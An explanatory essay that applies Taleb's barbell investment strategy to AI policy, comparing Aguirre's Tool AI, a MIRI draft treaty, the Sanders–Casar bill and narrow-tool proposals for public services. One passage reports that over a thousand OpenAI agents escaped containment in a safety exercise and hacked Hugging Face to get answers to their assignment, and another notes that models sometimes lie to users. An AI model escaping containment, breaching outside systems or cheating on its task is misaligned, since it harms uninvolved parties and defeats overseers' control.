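# Barbell strategies for AI: bold adoption of narrow tools, restraint on general agents

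## What is a barbell strategy, and why does it avoid the middle?

A barbell strategy manages risk by combining extreme caution with a few bold bets and avoiding moderate risks. The name comes from the weightlifter's bar, which carries its weight at the two ends. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, popularized the idea in *The Black Swan* (2007) and *Antifragile* (2012). He meant it first as financial advice, but he also applies it to other matters, such as research funding. For artificial intelligence, a barbell would mean quickly adopting bounded tools (AI systems with a defined task and no freedom to widen it) while tightly restricting general agents, which pursue goals across many domains with little human direction. Few people who propose something like this call it a barbell. Whether the investment argument supports their proposals depends on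 its assumptions, which are easiest to see in the original financial version.

### Taleb's advice and his reason for it

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb advises investors to put 85 to 90 percent of their money into the safest things they can find, such as Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government of up to a year. The remaining 10 to 15 percent goes into extremely speculative bets, preferably many of them, as in a venture capitalist's portfolio of start-ups. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the book quotes this passage, including a variant that Taleb treats as equivalent, in which the investor holds a speculative portfolio and insures it against losing more than about 15 percent. In *Antifragile*, as excerpted in Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb and barbells* (2013), the split is 90 percent in cash and 10 percent in the riskiest securities available. The investor then cannot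 lose more than 10 percent, as long as the cash is protected from inflation.

The cautious side of the barbell rules out ruin, while the bold side is there to benefit from what Taleb calls positive black swans, which are rare, unforeseen events with enormous benefits. The bold side can lose no more than the stake, but its potential gain has no fixed limit. Such a payoff is convex, meaning that it gains more from a favourable surprise than it loses from an equally large unfavourable one.

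Taleb challenges the option of holding a medium-risk asset by asking, "how do you know it is medium risk?" That label depends on somebody's estimate of how often the asset fails and how badly. The failures that matter most are rare, so the estimate is based on few or no observations of them. An investor in cash and long shots can be wrong about all the probabilities and still know the worst case. Someone who holds assets in the fragile middle does not know the worst case if those estimates are wrong, and may be exposed to a large loss that the usual measures of risk do not detect.

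*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a small example of how the loss stays hidden. A contract pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's market move in standard deviations, so it earns a little on quiet days and loses a lot on violent ones. In a week with five moves of size 1 and two days of no movement, the average move is 0.71 and the contract earns 2. In a week with six days of no movement and one move of size 5, the average move is again 0.71, but the contract earns 6 on the quiet days and loses 24 on the violent one, a net loss of 18. A trader who had forecast the average move perfectly would have gone bust. Taleb says something like this happened in 2017 to a firm that bet correctly on calm markets but still failed.

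He concludes that people should spend less effort predicting events and more arranging how events affect them, because they can't control the market but have a good deal of control over what they own.

### An example with 100 units

Suppose an investor splits 100 units into a 90/10 barbell. The 90 units earn 2 percent and grow to 91.8. The other 10 go on a bet that has a 20 percent chance of returning eight times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. The bet returns 16 units on average, so the barbell's mean result is 107.8 and its worst is 91.8.

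The alternative is a respectable fund that gains 9 percent in an ordinary year and loses 60 percent in a crash.

| Holding | Assumed probability | Mean result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbell | bet succeeds 20% of the time | 107.8 | 91.8 |
| Barbell | bet succeeds 10% of the time | 99.8 | 91.8 |
| Fund | crash in 1% of years | 108.3 | 40 |
| Fund | crash in 5% of years | 105.6 | 40 |

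If crashes come once in a hundred years, the fund has the higher mean. The two are equal at an annual crash probability of about 1.7 percent, or one crash in 57 years, and the barbell is ahead if crashes are more frequent than that. The ranking therefore depends on whether the true probability is 1 percent or 2 percent, which nobody can determine from a market's history. The 60 percent loss is also a guess, and a worse crash than anyone has seen would push the fund's worst case below 40.

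This problem doesn't affect the barbell's floor, but it does affect the average return. If the bet's chance of success is halved, the floor stays at 91.8, because it doesn't depend on any probability. The mean drops to 99.8, which is less than the investor started with. For the barbell to beat, on average, the 102 units that come from leaving all 100 in the safe asset, the bet must succeed more than 12.75 percent of the time. An error about the odds does as much damage to the return as it would in any other strategy, although Taleb writes as if an investor with a limited loss can be as aggressive as they like without understanding the odds.

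### What the entropy derivation proves

Mixing a safe asset with a risky one is an old idea in economics. James Tobin's work in the 1950s led to the theorem that every investor can hold some blend of a riskless asset and one well-diversified fund. In that theory, the risky part should vary as little as possible for the return it offers, whereas the risky part of a barbell should vary a great deal. In *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (2014), Geman, Geman and Taleb tried to show that the barbell follows from ignorance about returns. They observe that banks and funds know little about the full distribution of their returns but work under strict limits on losses, so their model fixes those limits and assumes as little as possible about the rest.

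Let X be the return on the whole portfolio and K a level of loss. Two constraints describe the bad outcomes. One sets the probability of doing worse than K, and the other sets the average result when that happens:

P(X ≤ K) = ε

E(X | X ≤ K) = ν₋

These say nothing about returns above K, so a third constraint fixes the overall mean, μ. That amounts to fixing the average result above K, written ν₊, because

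εν₋ + (1 − ε)ν₊ = μ.

Many distributions satisfy all three. Geman and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. Maximising it is a way of adding no information beyond the constraints. The solution is unique and has two pieces:

f(x) = ε f₋(x) + (1 − ε) f₊(x)

Here f₋ covers losses worse than K and decays exponentially below it, at an average distance of K − ν₋. Similarly, f₊ decays exponentially above K, at an average distance of ν₊ − K. If the investor tightens control until ν₋ equals K, the loss piece collapses into a spike at K, and no larger loss is possible. Someone who keeps 80 percent of a portfolio in a riskless asset has this kind of limit at a 20 percent loss, whatever model of returns is right. If the third constraint applies to the average logarithm of returns above K instead of their mean, the upper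 piece becomes a power law, which makes very large gains much more likely. In both cases, the result is what the paper calls a barbell, with as much certainty as possible about losses and as little as possible about gains.

With the floor of 91.8 and mean of 107.8 above, the result is 91.8 plus an exponentially distributed amount that averages 16. Small additions are the most likely, the chance of ending below 100 is about 40 percent, and the result has no upper limit.

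This is a real result about the shape of returns when little is known about them, but it does not establish that a barbell earns the most, because the derivation assumes the mean return. The barbell portfolio is "the optimal solution", in the paper's words, only in the sense that it maximises entropy. The derivation also gives no reason to avoid medium-risk assets. It deals with the return on the whole portfolio, and according to the paper, the individual components matter little once the tail is under control. A portfolio of ordinary shares with insurance against every loss beyond 10 percent would satisfy the same constraints. The case against the middle rests on Taleb's claim that its worst losses are badly estimated, and that claim needs its own evidence in each field where people apply it.

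### Ruin and repeated risks

Ruin is a loss that no later gain can make up for. A loss of 60 percent is painful but not ruinous. The investor still has 40 units and can get back to 100 with a gain of 150 percent, though that takes more than ten years at 9 percent a year. The fund becomes ruinous if the investor has borrowed as much again to buy more of it, because any fall beyond 50 percent wipes out everything they own.

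Small chances of ruin add up in a way that small chances of ordinary loss do not. If the probability of ruin is h in each year, and the years are independent, the probability of surviving T years is

(1 − h)^T.

If h is 1 percent, the chance of surviving is 99 percent over one year, 60.5 percent over 50 years and 36.6 percent over 100. The risk may seem worth taking in any single year, but someone who takes it every year will probably not last the century. The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Fifty years without disaster would occur 60.5 percent of the time if the yearly risk were 1 percent, and 36.4 percent of the time if it were 2 percent.

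Taleb illustrates the point with a casino. If a hundred people gamble there on one day and the 28th loses everything, the 29th is unaffected, and the average result across the hundred is a fair measure of the casino's edge. If one person gambles for a hundred days and loses everything on day 28, that person can't gamble on day 29. The average across many people is therefore a poor guide to what happens to one person over time. A person can even be ruined before a bet proves right. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer's fund failed when the price of options he had sold soared. A few weeks later the options expired worthless, as he had bet they would.

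The formula assumes that h stays constant, a limit that Taleb tends to pass over. A constant risk of ruin is fatal in the long run, but people may survive a risk that they learn to reduce quickly enough. For example, if the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the probability of surviving forever is about 98 percent.

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, is an older way for gamblers to avoid ruin. Under it, a gambler stakes the fraction of current wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. The stake shrinks after every loss, so the gambler never stakes the last unit. In the 100-unit example, the Kelly stake is about 8.3 units when the bet succeeds 20 percent of the time, close to the barbell's 10. When the bet succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the Kelly stake is zero. Geman and colleagues note that the method requires knowledge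 of the expected return as well as a firm worst case. The barbell requires less knowledge, but it provides no rule for the size of the bold side beyond what the investor can stand to lose.

The floor of 91.8 protects the investor for only one year. Someone who goes back to 90/10 after each loss and loses ten years in a row ends with about 42 units, hardly better off than the fund after its crash. If the chance of success is 20 percent each year, the chance of ten straight losses is nearly 11 percent.

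### When precaution should be absolute

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the precautionary principle for a narrow set of risks of ruin, where the possible harm is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it spreads through the whole system. Human extinction is their clearest case. Anyone proposing an action that carries such a risk must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

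They draw the line there for two reasons. Local harm is bounded even when someone has misjudged it, and survivors can learn from it. People can weigh it against benefits in the ordinary way. Harm that destroys the whole system leaves nobody to learn from it, so the evidence always arrives too late. They also treat such harm as infinite because it extends over all future time, so any probability of it above zero outweighs any finite benefit.

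Their standard reply to the charge of paralysis relies on the same distinction. A man who crosses the road risks his life, but his mistake does not kill the other pedestrians. For similar reasons, the principle exempts vaccines, and also antibiotics as long as their effects remain local. It exempts nuclear energy in small quantities because people have studied its dangers extensively and an accident is local. On this view, progress comes from tinkering in which mistakes stay bounded, which the principle allows. This resembles the barbell in that it flatly prohibits actions where a mistake would be final and leaves a good deal of freedom elsewhere.

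Treating harm as infinite seems to rule out inaction as well as action. Inaction can also carry some small chance of catastrophe, for instance if a forbidden technology would have averted one, and comparing two infinite harms doesn't show which option is better. The paper's answer is that adding a new risk to cure an old one is usually worse than removing the cause of the old one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is a judgement about typical cases and no longer a theorem.

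The principle depends mostly on sorting risks into local and systemic, and that sorting can also go wrong. The paper classes genetically modified crops as a systemic risk because they can cross with wild plants and spread irreversibly. Its answer to the complaint that its authors are not biologists is that nobody needs a carpenter to analyse roulette. But roulette has known rules, whereas how far a gene spreads and what it does when it gets there are biological questions that probability theory cannot answer. Anyone who applies the principle to another technology must also show that the harm would spread and could not be undone.

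### Is any holding safe enough?

In *Risk-Free Bonds Aren't* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, objected to the cautious side of the barbell. He argued that Taleb's strategy did not take enough account of plausible black swans in which even Treasury bills would fail. A government can default, or it can repay in money that buys very little.

Safety also has more than one dimension. A Treasury bill is safe in dollars, but it offers no shelter in a hurricane, and its owner may lose access to it under a government that persecutes people like them. Friends abroad or a useful skill might be worth more then. These disasters don't affect which financial assets to hold, because they would make shares or gold in a bank vault just as useless. But they do matter to anyone who wants to use the barbell as a general rule for life or policy. The cautious side then has to be safe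 in every dimension that matters, and no such option may exist.

Within finance, recent evidence favours a narrow reading of Taleb's advice. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) finds that long-term US government bonds no longer behave like a safe asset. Investors used to accept a lower yield on them than on close substitutes, and their price tended to rise when shares fell. Between 2017 and 2025, however, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded on average 0.22 percentage points more than comparable foreign government bonds, after adjusting for currency risk. Since 2022, Treasury prices have mostly moved in the same direction as share prices. In March 2020, as the pandemic struck, the ten-year yield rose by 0.68 points in eight trading days, so the price fell just when holders would have wanted it to rise. By the summer of 2026, higher long-term yields had led the Treasury to announce a $4 billion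 buyback of long-term bonds (Axios, *Treasury bonds are becoming less special*, 2026).

Short maturities have done better. Lustig cites work finding that during the tariff shock of April 2025, short-term debt kept both its premium and its usefulness as a hedge, while long bonds lost theirs. This is to be expected, because the buyer of a 90-day bill has to foresee a default or currency collapse only about three months ahead, not decades ahead like the buyer of a 30-year bond. Inflation remains the weak spot. From 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve held long-term yields at or below 2.5 percent, and when inflation reached 14 percent in 1947, savers lost heavily in real terms even though the government paid what it owed. An investor can still find a nearly riskless holding by choosing carefully and checking on it from time to time.

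### Is the bold side worth its price?

The harder objection concerns the other 10 percent. Econlib's *From the London Times* (2008) argues that most people who follow Taleb will lose money, because the speculative part usually goes to zero and the safe part earns too little to cover the loss. This is correct, and the worked example also loses money in four years out of five. A strategy can still have a good average return if its occasional wins are large enough, so the barbell depends on whether bets that offer such wins are cheap enough.

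Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, surveyed evidence from a wide range of markets. Investors who bought insurance against financial catastrophe, or held speculative assets that resemble lottery tickets, earned poor long-run returns, while those who sold them earned good returns. Buyers probably pay too much because they enjoy the prospect of a huge gain or the comfort of protection.

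Taleb replied in a 2013 comment in the same journal that the survey had left out the events that determine the result, including the 1987 stock market crash. He calculated that an option that pays only after an extreme move can return 5,000 times its daily cost when the move comes, so one day's gain can cover about twenty years of those costs. He also said Ilmanen had ignored bank loans, which, much like selling insurance, usually earn a little but occasionally lose a great deal. Taleb cited an estimate of more than $5 trillion for the losses of 2008. Ilmanen answered that he had never recommended selling insurance. He had found that it pays in the long run but suffers sharp losses in bad times, and he thought Taleb was placing great confidence in prior beliefs.

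The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Taleb accepts that options close to the current market price are expensive, and says he used to sell them himself. The dispute is about options that protect against extreme crashes, which are so rare that a few decades of data provide little evidence that these options are either overpriced or a bargain. Cost remains a concern in more recent work. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) describes put options, which gain when the market falls, as the strongest protection in a sudden crash. But it notes that an investor who keeps renewing them often pays a persistent cost, because the volatility priced into index options tends to exceed the volatility that follows.

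Taleb also defends the barbell by comparing it to insurance. People insure their houses without asking what return the policy earns, he writes in *Antifragile*, and the barbell insures survival in the same way. The comparison works for the cautious side, and for the variant in which an investor insures a speculative portfolio, but not for the bold side of a 90/10 barbell. The 90 units in cash already guarantee survival, so the other 10 insure nothing. The investor spends them on a chance of a large gain, and has every reason to ask about the price. Taleb's *Glossary* to *The Black Swan* warns against comparing such bets to lottery tickets, because a lottery prize is capped and a successful company's profits are not. That distinction is fair, but an investor can still overpay for a chance at an unlimited gain.

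### Six conditions

Together, the example, the derivation and the objections suggest that the case for a barbell depends on six conditions. An investor can often meet all six, at least roughly.

1. A nearly riskless holding exists. It has to keep its value in the very events that destroy other holdings, since that is when its owner will need it.

2. The loss on the bold side is capped. Someone who buys an option can lose only what it cost. Someone who sells one, or who bets with borrowed money, can lose far more than the sum set aside, and a 10 percent limit on the stake then limits nothing.

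3. The upside on the bold side is worth its price. The floor survives if this fails, but the investor would do better to hold the safe asset alone.

4. The middle hides its risk. If people could measure the odds of a crash as exactly as a casino measures the odds at roulette, they could simply compare the averages and the worst cases, and sometimes the fund would deserve to win.

5. A loss on one side cannot reach the other. If the bank that holds the 90 units has lent heavily to the ventures behind the other 10, a single failure may take both.

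6. One investor sets the weights and resets them. After a winning year in the example, 80 of the 171.8 units come from the bet. If they stay in bets of the same kind, 47 percent of the portfolio is at risk, and the barbell is gone unless somebody with authority over both sides moves the money back.

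## What would a barbell for AI consist of, and who proposes one?

An investor building a barbell has to decide which asset is safe and which is the long shot. There are two ways to make that choice for AI, and they lead to different policies.

In the abstention version, society adopts bounded tools quickly and widely as the bold side of the barbell. The cautious side is not building or using general agents at all, for fear that they could cause ruin. The small-stake version is closer to the barbell in finance. Bounded tools become the cautious side, like Treasury bills, and receive most of the money and effort, while a small share goes to general agents in the hope of an enormous gain.

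### Opposite advice about small experiments

Suppose a laboratory wants to spend 1 percent of its budget on a general agent that runs research projects by itself. Under the small-stake version, this is a good use of the money, and other laboratories should try something similar, since Taleb prefers many speculative bets to a single one. Under the abstention version, nobody should run the experiment, however little it costs.

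The disagreement is about whether a small stake guarantees a small loss. Suppose the 10-unit bet in the earlier example also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the 90 units in the safe asset. The worst case would fall from 91.8 units to zero, and it would still be zero with a stake of 1 unit if the chance of destruction stayed the same. Spreading the money over many such bets would increase the risk. With a thousand independent bets, the chance that at least one destroys the safe asset is about 63 percent.

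Supporters of small experiments can reply that good containment would cap the loss, and that people learn how general agents fail only by running them. An incident from the summer of 2026 gives both claims only limited support. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People did learn from the incident, but it harmed a company that had no part in the exercise. The harm was nowhere near ruin, and one incident is little evidence of how likely ruin is. It does show that the budget of an experiment with agents is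 a poor guide to the most harm it can do.

The abstention version also lacks the reserve that a financial barbell provides. An investor still has 90 units in Treasury bills after the bold bets fail, but a decision not to build general agents leaves nothing comparable to fall back on if bounded tools cause serious harm. Abstention is closer to the precautionary principle of Taleb and his colleagues. It makes sense to call it a barbell only if the losses from the tools are also capped.

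### Who has applied the word to AI

Taleb does not seem to have applied the barbell to AI agents himself. In January 2025, he complained that too many investors were bidding up AI shares without properly understanding how the technology works (Fortune, 2025). He called technology firms "gray swans" because investors underestimate how far their prices can move in a day. His warning was about which shares to own, so it offers no guidance on which AI systems to build.

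The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Prepare for the Next 5 Years* explicitly uses Taleb's barbell to advise individuals about their skills. The safe end consists of fundamentals, such as clear writing, that would stay useful even if AI agents took over all paid work. The other end consists of small bets that become valuable if a particular future arrives. This small-stake barbell suits the problem well because someone who spends a month learning a program that soon disappears loses only that month.

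Several proposals for AI policy have roughly the shape of a barbell, but the comparison is an interpretation and not their authors' own.

### Aguirre's three properties

The proposal closest to the abstention version comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He wants governments to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, above all, of superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. People often define AGI as "human-level AI", but he finds this too vague, since it does not say which humans or which abilities. He defines it as the combination of three properties:

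- high autonomy, or independence of action
- high generality, or breadth of scope and adaptability
- high intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

A full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*, he uses these properties to sort the systems that people could build instead. The least worrying have only one of them. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but not very capable, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is very capable but only at Go. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and will take "major efforts to manage". He would rule out only systems with all three.

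He calls everything short of that combination Tool AI. This includes a system that answers questions on any subject but does not act on the answers, and a general system with human but not superhuman ability. It also includes a powerful system built from several components, as long as people can follow and control what it does. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, but in the way a chainsaw is rather than the way a pet tiger is.

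He requires two kinds of human control over these tools. First, people must be closely involved in what the system does and must not hand over the important decisions. Second, if a system acts autonomously, its scope needs a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already provide such numbers in other safety-critical fields. The strongest reason to believe one would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs today, but he admits that extending this to AI is very ambitious.

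To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes caps on the computation used to train and run AI, partly built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability. He is also more specific than most about the bold side, suggesting an Apollo-scale government programme to develop secure chips, verifiably secure software, AI for scientific research, and methods for proving that AI systems have certain properties. He expects such tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, though more slowly.

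His proposal differs from a barbell in allowing a middle category. Systems with two of the three properties would remain legal under heavier supervision, and the rules would grow stricter as risk increases. A barbell investor holds no medium-risk assets. He would also regulate tools, with strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify and laws against AI systems that impersonate people. He thinks tools are "probably" manageable while they stay about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025, which is a weaker assurance than the capped loss a barbell gives an investor.

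It may also be too late to abstain. Axios reported that when OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. He may not have meant the term in Aguirre's sense. But if the most capable agents already combine the three properties to a high degree, enforcing the limit would mean withdrawing products that people use, which is politically much harder than declining to build them.

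### A draft treaty based on computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Four of its researchers wrote a possible treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

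Their reasoning is close to the argument about ruin. AI systems that remain tools could still help people wage war, build biological weapons or run a police state, and the results might be unprecedented catastrophes. The researchers think humanity would probably survive these but could not recover from systems that permanently took power away from people. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and the researchers consider even that figure unacceptable.

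They would prefer to set limits according to what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so the draft counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Developers could use up to 10²² operations without asking anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report their code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the training used only methods on an approved list. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. For further training of an existing model, the upper limit would be 10²³.

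These limits would apply to self-driving cars and medical AI too, unless the coalition's technical body exempted them. It could let such projects exceed 10²⁴ operations under its oversight, or approve those in the monitored band by default. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

The draft also limits hardware and research. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could operate a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, those chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The draft restricts research because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, historically by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and the limit would no longer be effective.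 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bans on research are normally a bad idea, and they want this one to be as narrow as possible.

This is the most thorough version of the cautious side proposed in this group, but it doesn't separate bounded tools from general agents. A small general agent could fall below every threshold, while a large specialised model would need an exemption. Because the draft concentrates on training, people could keep using existing general-purpose models, including as agents. It also keeps a middle band of monitored training runs, in which the largest permitted run uses a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. On the bold side, the coalition would encourage safe, specialised uses of AI, but the draft contains no programme to speed up their adoption. Its designers accept that the world would forgo some beneficial capabilities.

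The *Statement on Superintelligence* is shorter than the MIRI draft and has far more supporters. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed it in October 2025. Scher and colleagues report that it demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can happen safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. It does not specify how governments would define or detect superintelligence, and the MIRI draft is one attempt to do so. A person could sign the *Statement* while being bold, cautious or indifferent about everything short of superintelligence, so it provides at most the restraint end of a barbell.

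### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a similar prohibition in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban both systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

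The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The table compares the bill's threshold with the limits on new models in the MIRI draft.

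| Operations used in training | MIRI draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Outside the pause |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with approval and monitoring | Outside the pause |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Illegal without an exemption | Outside the pause |
| 10²⁵ or more | Illegal without an exemption | Paused, then legal with a charter |

The third row matters in practice because training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would break the treaty but would not fall under the American pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

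Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence became narrower during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued before the full text, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might well have covered Astra, if Brockman's description of it was right. The bill itself covers only systems that outperform humans in most domains.

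Another provision could widen the ban again. Roll Call reports that it extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Scher and colleagues note that existing models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A ban on every system capable of deception could therefore apply to ordinary chatbots. Stan, by contrast, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for.

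The bill resembles a barbell in that it bans the most extreme systems outright and leaves most smaller ones alone. Casar said it would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the reports describe no measures to make hospitals or businesses adopt AI faster. Powerful systems short of superintelligence could also return under licence once the department has set its rules, whereas a barbell is supposed to leave that middle empty.

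Critics object to both the ban and the pause. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argued in response to the first announcement that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The strength of this objection to the pause depends on whether those gains require the largest models or whether smaller, specialised models can provide most of them. Two other members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, propose a much milder approach. Common Dreams reports that their Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents. They accept that organisations will use agents, and they want to make that use safer, so their bill belongs in the middle of the range.

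The Sanders–Casar bill has little chance of becoming law soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

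### Narrow tools first in public services

The proposals so far mainly aim to prevent catastrophe, but a more modest one addresses everyday failures in public services. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, July 2026) argues that British public services should prefer narrow tools wherever they are a practical option, and that police forces should pause their operational use of general-purpose models. Unlike the earlier proposals, it draws the line at large language models themselves, whether or not they act autonomously. This includes a chatbot that an officer asks to summarise a witness statement, though nobody would call it a general agent.

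They compare narrow tools and general-purpose models on four properties that official guidance on AI usually emphasises, beginning with accuracy. The developers of a face-matching tool must decide in advance what counts as a correct match and collect labelled examples. They can then test the tool on new examples and calculate how often it is wrong. A summary of a witness statement, however, has no single correct form, and it can mislead by leaving out something important even if every sentence in it is true.

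A measured error rate also makes bias easier to detect. If a face-matching tool makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another, testers can find the gap and developers can try to correct it by changing the training data. Bias in written text is harder to measure. A model might describe people from one group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed" for the same behavior. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that language models could pass direct tests for bias and still associate race with criminality in indirect tests.

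Explainability means being able to find out why a system gave an answer. With a narrow tool, developers can change one input at a time and see how the output changes, or choose a design simple enough for people to read. A language model can generate reasons for its answer, but experiments show that these often do not reflect what produced it, so a police officer who reads a convincing explanation can't tell whether it is the real one.

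The last property is accountability. An officer who acts on a risk score still has to weigh it against other evidence, but a general-purpose model may write the whole analysis for the officer. Checking that analysis properly would mean redoing the work, which would remove most of the time saved. Without that check, it is unclear who made the judgement.

Relins and Birks are persuasive about open-ended writing but less so about simpler uses of the same models. A police force could ask a language model whether each of 5,000 old reports mentions a weapon, compare its answers with those of trained staff and calculate error rates for different groups, much as it would with a narrow tool. They are right that a new version of the model might behave differently, but the force can address that by repeating the test. Narrow tools also have a poor record in some areas of criminal justice, as they acknowledge.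 Measuring a tool's error rate allows people to reject a bad tool but doesn't ensure that they will.

Their recommendations would let an agency adopt general-purpose AI after documenting that no narrow tool would do, which they expect to be true in many cases. The pause in policing would end once an independent regulator decided that researchers had developed suitable tests and gathered enough evidence about specific police tasks. The pause would cover any product that contains a general-purpose model, even if its maker sells it as a specialised tool.

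This argument is less about ruin than about the fragile middle. Relins and Birks argue that nobody can say how often a police chatbot fails or in what way, much as Taleb asks how an investor knows that an asset is medium risk. They want to gather the missing evidence, whereas Taleb doubts that evidence about rare disasters can ever be good enough. Gathering evidence seems the better remedy for a police force that produces thousands of summaries a year, since ordinary errors will be frequent enough to count.

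Relins and Birks also do not recommend fast adoption. They count it as an advantage that narrow tools need labelled data, specialists and time, because this keeps the number of new systems low enough for regulators and auditors to examine them. A government that rushed to install hundreds of narrow tools would lose some of the protection that makes them preferable.

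## Can an AI tool be kept narrow?

The AI barbell needs a line between bounded tools and general agents that an inspector can check. Aguirre's combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence describes the systems beyond that line, but a definition alone doesn't stop a tool from drifting over it. A tool that helps researchers find scientific papers can illustrate three ways to draw the line:

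- By training: the model inside the tool has only the skills it needs to find and rank papers.
- By permissions: the model is general-purpose, but the software around it lets it do nothing except search one database and display the results.
- By use: the tool could do other work, but the university's rules allow only literature searches.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark avoids the choice by counting any AI as a tool if people can control it and use it for particular purposes. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with such systems. His definition includes self-driving cars, which are autonomous but can do little except drive. But people keep tools narrow in the hope of controlling them, and they still need a way to find out whether they can.

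### Training a model with only certain skills

Testers can check whether a model is narrow by giving it tasks outside its domain, then trying to teach it the skills it seems to lack with a little extra training. If a skill comes back quickly, it was hidden rather than absent. Failing these tests is stronger evidence that a model is broad than passing them is that it is narrow, because nobody can test for every skill.

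Building such a model is also difficult. The best AI systems for mathematics or programming have learned a lot about cooking and Roman history too. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates whether some narrow skills can only be learned through broad training.

Researchers invented a task in which a neural network receives 64 random bits and the settings of four switches. Each switch corresponds to a fixed group of four bits, which the network has to learn. When one switch is on, the network must output whether that switch's group contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four are on, it must do the same for the 16 bits in the four groups combined.

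They trained 40 networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they mixed in the four simpler problems, 27 out of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which showed the 16-bit problem. The 16-bit problem is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits, and a network that has learned the simpler problems can combine their answers.

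Michaud and his co-authors admit that the task is contrived. They point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a library of text. Their experiment shows that narrow skills can depend on broad training, but it doesn't show how many useful skills do.

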